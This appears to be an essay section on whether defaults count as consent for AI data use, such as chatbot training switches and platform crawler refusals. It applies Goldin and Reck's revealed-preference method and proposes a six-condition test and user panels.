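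Solove wouldn't abolish consent, because some people gladly trade their data for a discount. He would have the law treat most privacy consent as "murky", so that it gives a company only a weak licence to use the data. The company would also have duties to obtain consent properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and avoid unreasonable risks. Under this rule, OpenAI might still train on the chats of people who left the switch on. But if a user who had opted out gave one answer a thumbs up, OpenAI would have more trouble defending its use of the entire conversation, since few people would expect that.

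### Finding out what people want from two defaults

If defaults should serve people by their own standards, someone has to find out what those people want. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how to learn part of this from behaviour alone, without observing anyone under both defaults.

In a hypothetical example, an internet company wants to use customers' data to target adverts. Under an opt-in rule 40% of customers allow it, and under an opt-out rule 65% do. The 40% had to act against the default, so they presumably want to share and would also have shared under the opt-out rule. Likewise, the 35% who refuse under the opt-out rule would presumably also have refused under the opt-in rule. That makes 75% of customers consistent choosers, while the other 25% accept whichever default they are given. Among the consistent choosers, 40 out of 75, or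 53%, prefer sharing.

If s₀ is the proportion who share under the opt-in rule and s₁ the proportion who share under the opt-out rule, the general formula is

proportion of consistent choosers who prefer sharing = s₀ / (s₀ + 1 − s₁).

In the earlier invented chatbot example, 3% of users share under the opt-in rule and 93% under the opt-out rule. The consistent choosers are the 3% who share under both rules and the 7% who refuse under both, which is 10% of users. Three in ten of these consistent choosers prefer sharing.

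The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- **The default does not change what people want.** This fails if users take a switch that starts on as advice that sharing is good for them.
- **The people under each default are alike.** Random assignment ensures this. A comparison of Claude's users before and after the change in autumn 2025 might not, because news about AI training could have changed their opinions in between.
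- **Consistent choosers want what they choose.** This fails if people make the same mistake under both defaults, for example because the wording of the switch is confusing.
- **Nobody does the opposite of the default just because it is the default.** This fails if some users would share when the company asks but refuse when it presumes.

The last failure can matter a lot when few users choose consistently. Suppose 2 of every 100 users resent the presumption behind a default and choose against it. They are among the 3 who share under the opt-in rule and the 7 who refuse under the opt-out rule. Without them, 1 user consistently shares and 5 consistently refuse, so the true proportion of sharers among consistent choosers is 17%, not 30%. Goldin and Reck show that such people always pull the estimate towards one half, which makes 30% an upper limit in this example.

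### The people who follow the default

The preferences of the other 90 chatbot users are harder to determine. If the four assumptions hold, the proportion of all users who prefer sharing must lie between the two observed figures, 3% and 93%, which is almost no information. To narrow the range, a researcher has to assume something about how people who follow the default differ from people who don't.

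The simplest assumption is that people who keep whichever default they are given have the same preferences as people who change the setting, so 30% of them prefer sharing too. This is correct in the invented example only because people on both sides were equally likely to notice the switch and act. If people who prefer sharing were half as likely to notice and act, the sharing rate under the opt-in rule would fall from 3% to 1.5%, and the formula would give 18%, although 30% of users would still want to share.

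Goldin and Reck used several assumptions to estimate how many employees wanted to join the company pension plan that Madrian and Shea had studied. In their data, 49% of employees joined when they had to sign up and 86% when the company enrolled them automatically. About 63% were therefore consistent choosers, who would make the same choice under either default, and 78% of those preferred to join. Groups with more consistent choosers also tended to be keener on the plan, which suggests that people who followed the default were less keen. After adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, Goldin and Reck estimate that 71% of those who followed the default and 75% of all employees wanted to join. Under a different model, which assumes that people are more likely to act when they have more at stake, the estimates are 56% and 69%.

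Under either model, a majority of employees probably wanted the plan, and the company could reasonably cite that as a reason for enrolling people. But it can't say that the 37% who would have followed either default had decided to save.

Researchers can learn more about people who follow defaults by making the choice easier for a randomly selected group. In another of Goldin and Reck's hypothetical examples, with the ordinary controls, 40% of people share when the default is not to share and 65% when the default is to share. This means 75% are consistent choosers, who would choose the same option under either default. When the choice is easier, the sharing rates are 45% and 50%, and consistent choosers rise to 95%. Only a quarter of the additional 20% prefer sharing, compared with 53% of the original consistent choosers. An AI company could run this experiment with a clearer switch, and might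 find that people who had followed the default object to sharing more often than those who had chosen consistently.

All of this assumes that people who follow the default have a preference. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that some would deny this. If people who follow the default have no settled view, the only preferences that count are those of the consistent choosers, who are a tenth of the users in the chatbot example. Their preferences would be a poor basis for saying that users as a whole support or oppose training.

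### A test with six conditions

Taken together, these arguments suggest six conditions for treating an outcome as a person's real choice:

1. They knew about the setting and roughly what it did.
2. Refusing cost about as much as accepting.
3. A refusal took effect.
4. Refusing did not cost them anything unrelated.
5. They could reverse the decision.
6. They would have ended up with the same outcome under the opposite default.

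The sixth condition is the hardest to check because nobody can see what a person would have done under the other default. Someone who switches away from a default almost certainly meets the condition, unless they are being contrary, but someone who keeps the default may not. Refusing under an opt-out rule is therefore better evidence of a choice than accepting.

The sixth condition also shouldn't disqualify everyone who fails it. A user may know exactly what the training switch does, not mind much either way, and leave it at its default. By Sunstein's reasoning, that user has chosen to let the company decide. The company could fairly say the user went along with training, but not that the user wanted it.

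| Condition | Chatbot training switch that starts on | Shop platform that refuses AI crawlers for its merchants | Automatic protections for a teenager | Developer approving an agent's commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of the setting | Often not | Many probably didn't | Unclear | Saw the prompt but may not have read it |
| Similar cost | No, sharing takes no action | No, refusing takes no action | No, leaving means proving they are an adult | Yes, though refusing can hold up the work |
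| Refusal took effect | For new chats, if the company keeps its word | Only the AI companies know | A teenager mostly can't refuse | Yes |
| Nothing unrelated lost | Yes now, but not in 2023 | Yes, if shops stay in search results | A teenager mostly can't refuse | Usually |
| Reversible | Only for future chats | Yes, the merchant can permit training later | Parents can change some settings | Often for edited files, but not for a leaked password |
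| Same under the opposite default | Unknown | Rarely, judging by platforms where refusal is off | Doubtful | Often, but perhaps from habit |

The entries describe ChatGPT's current training switch, Shoptet's default for Czech and Slovak shops, and ChatGPT for Teens. Other products could do better or worse.

For the training switch, a company could meet most of the conditions by asking a clear question and honouring the answer. It couldn't fully meet the fifth, because what a model has learned is hard to remove. It could at least tell people this before they answer, since many think that opting out undoes past training.

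Shoptet's refusals are poor records of what merchants decided. Lawenda's benchmark is the rightholder's informed choice, and a line that a platform adds to existing shops falls well short of it. But the mistake is easier to correct than in the chatbot case. A merchant who wants AI companies to train on the shop's pages can permit it next year and lose little by waiting, but pages already in a model can't be taken out. It therefore makes sense to require more evidence of a choice before treating silence as permission than before treating it as refusal.

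A default refusal can still harm people who refuse deliberately. Lawenda cites research on earlier privacy signals, including Do Not Track. Their effect depended on whether the companies receiving them accepted them as the user's own choice. If AI companies come to assume that platforms add refusals automatically, they may give less weight to the ones merchants wrote themselves.

The developer meets more of the conditions than the chatbot user does, and also performs an affirmative act each time. Yet Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands it planted. A developer who approves everything gets the same result whether the agent asks before running commands or runs them unless stopped. Goldin and Reck's method would count that developer as a consistent chooser. But the developer is making the same mistake under both defaults, which the method's third assumption rules out.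 An affirmative act therefore doesn't guarantee that someone made a real choice, even though it is much easier to record than a thought.

All six conditions assume that a decision concerns only the person making it, but decisions about messages often concern other people too. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) considers AI assistants in messaging apps that use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. It recommends that these assistants generally stay off until users opt in, and lists "group consent" among the issues a company has to work out. If one member of a group chat turns on an assistant that reads the conversation, the others may not have made any choice. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when someone pastes a friend's message into a chatbot to ask how to reply.

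### Asking everyone everything

An obvious objection is that people who were asked many questions, however careful, would give less thought to each one. Solove says this happens under European law, which can require separate consent for each use of a person's data.

In the invented chatbot example, 70 of every 100 users would rather not share their data for training, and 30 would rather share it. The opt-out rule leaves 63 users sharing against their wishes, and the opt-in rule leaves 27 not sharing although they would like to. A clear question that everyone answers carefully would prevent all of these errors, but all 100 users would have to take the trouble to decide.

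If both kinds of error are equally bad, asking is better than the opt-out rule when an error is more than about 1.6 times as bad for a user as having to make a decision, and better than the opt-in rule when an error is more than about 3.7 times as bad. For a question that takes ten seconds to answer, the second threshold is equivalent to losing 37 seconds. Many people would presumably give up more time than that to keep a conversation about their health out of a model.

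Now suppose 50 of the 100 users press "Accept" without reading, and 35 of them would rather have refused. Asking then produces 35 errors, which is still far fewer than the opt-out rule produces but more than the opt-in rule does. Habitual clicking is therefore a good reason to leave training off and stop asking, rather than to leave training on.

Companies can also save people's attention for the decisions that need it. Training is worth asking about because people disagree and the result is hard to undo, while a chatbot's use of bullet points doesn't need a question. But each company may think its own question deserves an answer, and someone who uses six AI products will then have six questions to answer. A single answer that applied to every chatbot would take much less of people's time.

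### Good defaults that nobody chose

A default can also be justified without being anyone's choice. Few people would say a 14-year-old must agree before their account blocks instructions for self-harm. The justification depends on whether the protection works and whom it burdens. In *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, a review of 61 studies, Lemken (2021) advises weighing costs and benefits before setting a default, because whether people gain or lose from it depends on their preferences. A default contract for greener electricity may be good overall but leave some households paying more for something they don't value. Similarly, a filter that protects others could deny a 17-year-old a useful answer for a school essay on eating disorders.

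A company that justifies locking a setting for users' own good can't also claim that users chose it. Meta can argue that Teen Accounts make teenagers safer, but it can't treat younger teenagers' continued use of the accounts as a sign of satisfaction when it has locked them in.

An AI company might defend training on ordinary users' chats in the same way. It would then have to show that the training benefits those users more than the loss of privacy harms them, and that volunteers' chats would not work nearly as well. The company would also be making this judgment while having a large stake in the outcome.

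The remaining defence of a default is that it matches what most people want. Bioethics Today argues that automatic voter registration and school meals wrong nobody, and Lemken reports that some scholars think a default's legitimacy depends partly on majority support. Following the majority is reasonable when people can easily recover from a default that doesn't suit them. In Goldin and Reck's pension case, perhaps a quarter of employees would have preferred not to join, but they could stop contributing. Even if three-quarters of chatbot users were happy to share their conversations, the company couldn't undo the sharing for the other quarter.

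A default can also create its own majority support. Lemken describes evidence that people come to like what they are used to, such as a thicker dessert, and notes that a default could therefore become more legitimate just by lasting. A company that turned on training for everyone and held a vote five years later might win because people had grown used to it.

People also seem to recognise that keeping a default reveals less about a person than taking an action does. Lemken cites research in which observers saw organ donation as more altruistic in countries where donors must opt in, and saw charitable donors as less motivated if the donation had been the default.

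### Who should set the rule

Active choice gives the best evidence of what each person wants, if people read the question. It is hard to predict how many would agree. In the early experiments on surveys and organ donation, people who had to choose answered much like those under the opt-out rule. But in the studies Lemken reviewed, active choice tended to give results closer to those of the default that the designer didn't want. An AI company that replaced its opt-out rule with a question might therefore lose a little of its training data or most of it. That uncertainty is a reason to ask, since the company doesn't know what its users would say.

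A disclosed default takes less effort. The company keeps the switch on but tells people plainly that it is on, why, and how to turn it off. Lemken finds that defaults with this kind of transparency are about as effective as defaults without it. That is reassuring for a government that wants to increase pension saving honestly, but it is harder to interpret for consent. People may have read the disclosure and agreed, or they may have ignored it, and the results would look the same either way. Disclosure helps with the first of the six conditions but doesn't show that the sixth holds. A company could find out by asking a random sample of people who kept the default whether they remembered the notice and what they thought it meant.

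A body that represents the people affected by a default could also choose it. A chatbot company might pay a few hundred randomly chosen users to spend a weekend hearing from its engineers and critics, then choose the default for the training setting. A shop platform could ask an elected committee of merchants to choose its default. Everyone else could still change the setting. This deals with Solove's problem of scale, because a few people do the reading for everyone, and with the conflict of interest, because the company that wants the data no longer picks the default.

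The company could influence such a panel through the questions it asked or the experts it invited, so somebody independent would have to run the process. The panel would also have to settle on one default for people who disagree. If 55% of its members favoured training and 45% opposed it, requiring users to choose would serve them better than either default, and the panel should be free to recommend that.

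If a panel of informed users with no stake in the company's profits chose an opt-out rule, the company could say that the panel thought the rule was fair. But it still couldn't treat silence as consent from a user who had never heard of the panel or the opt-out switch.
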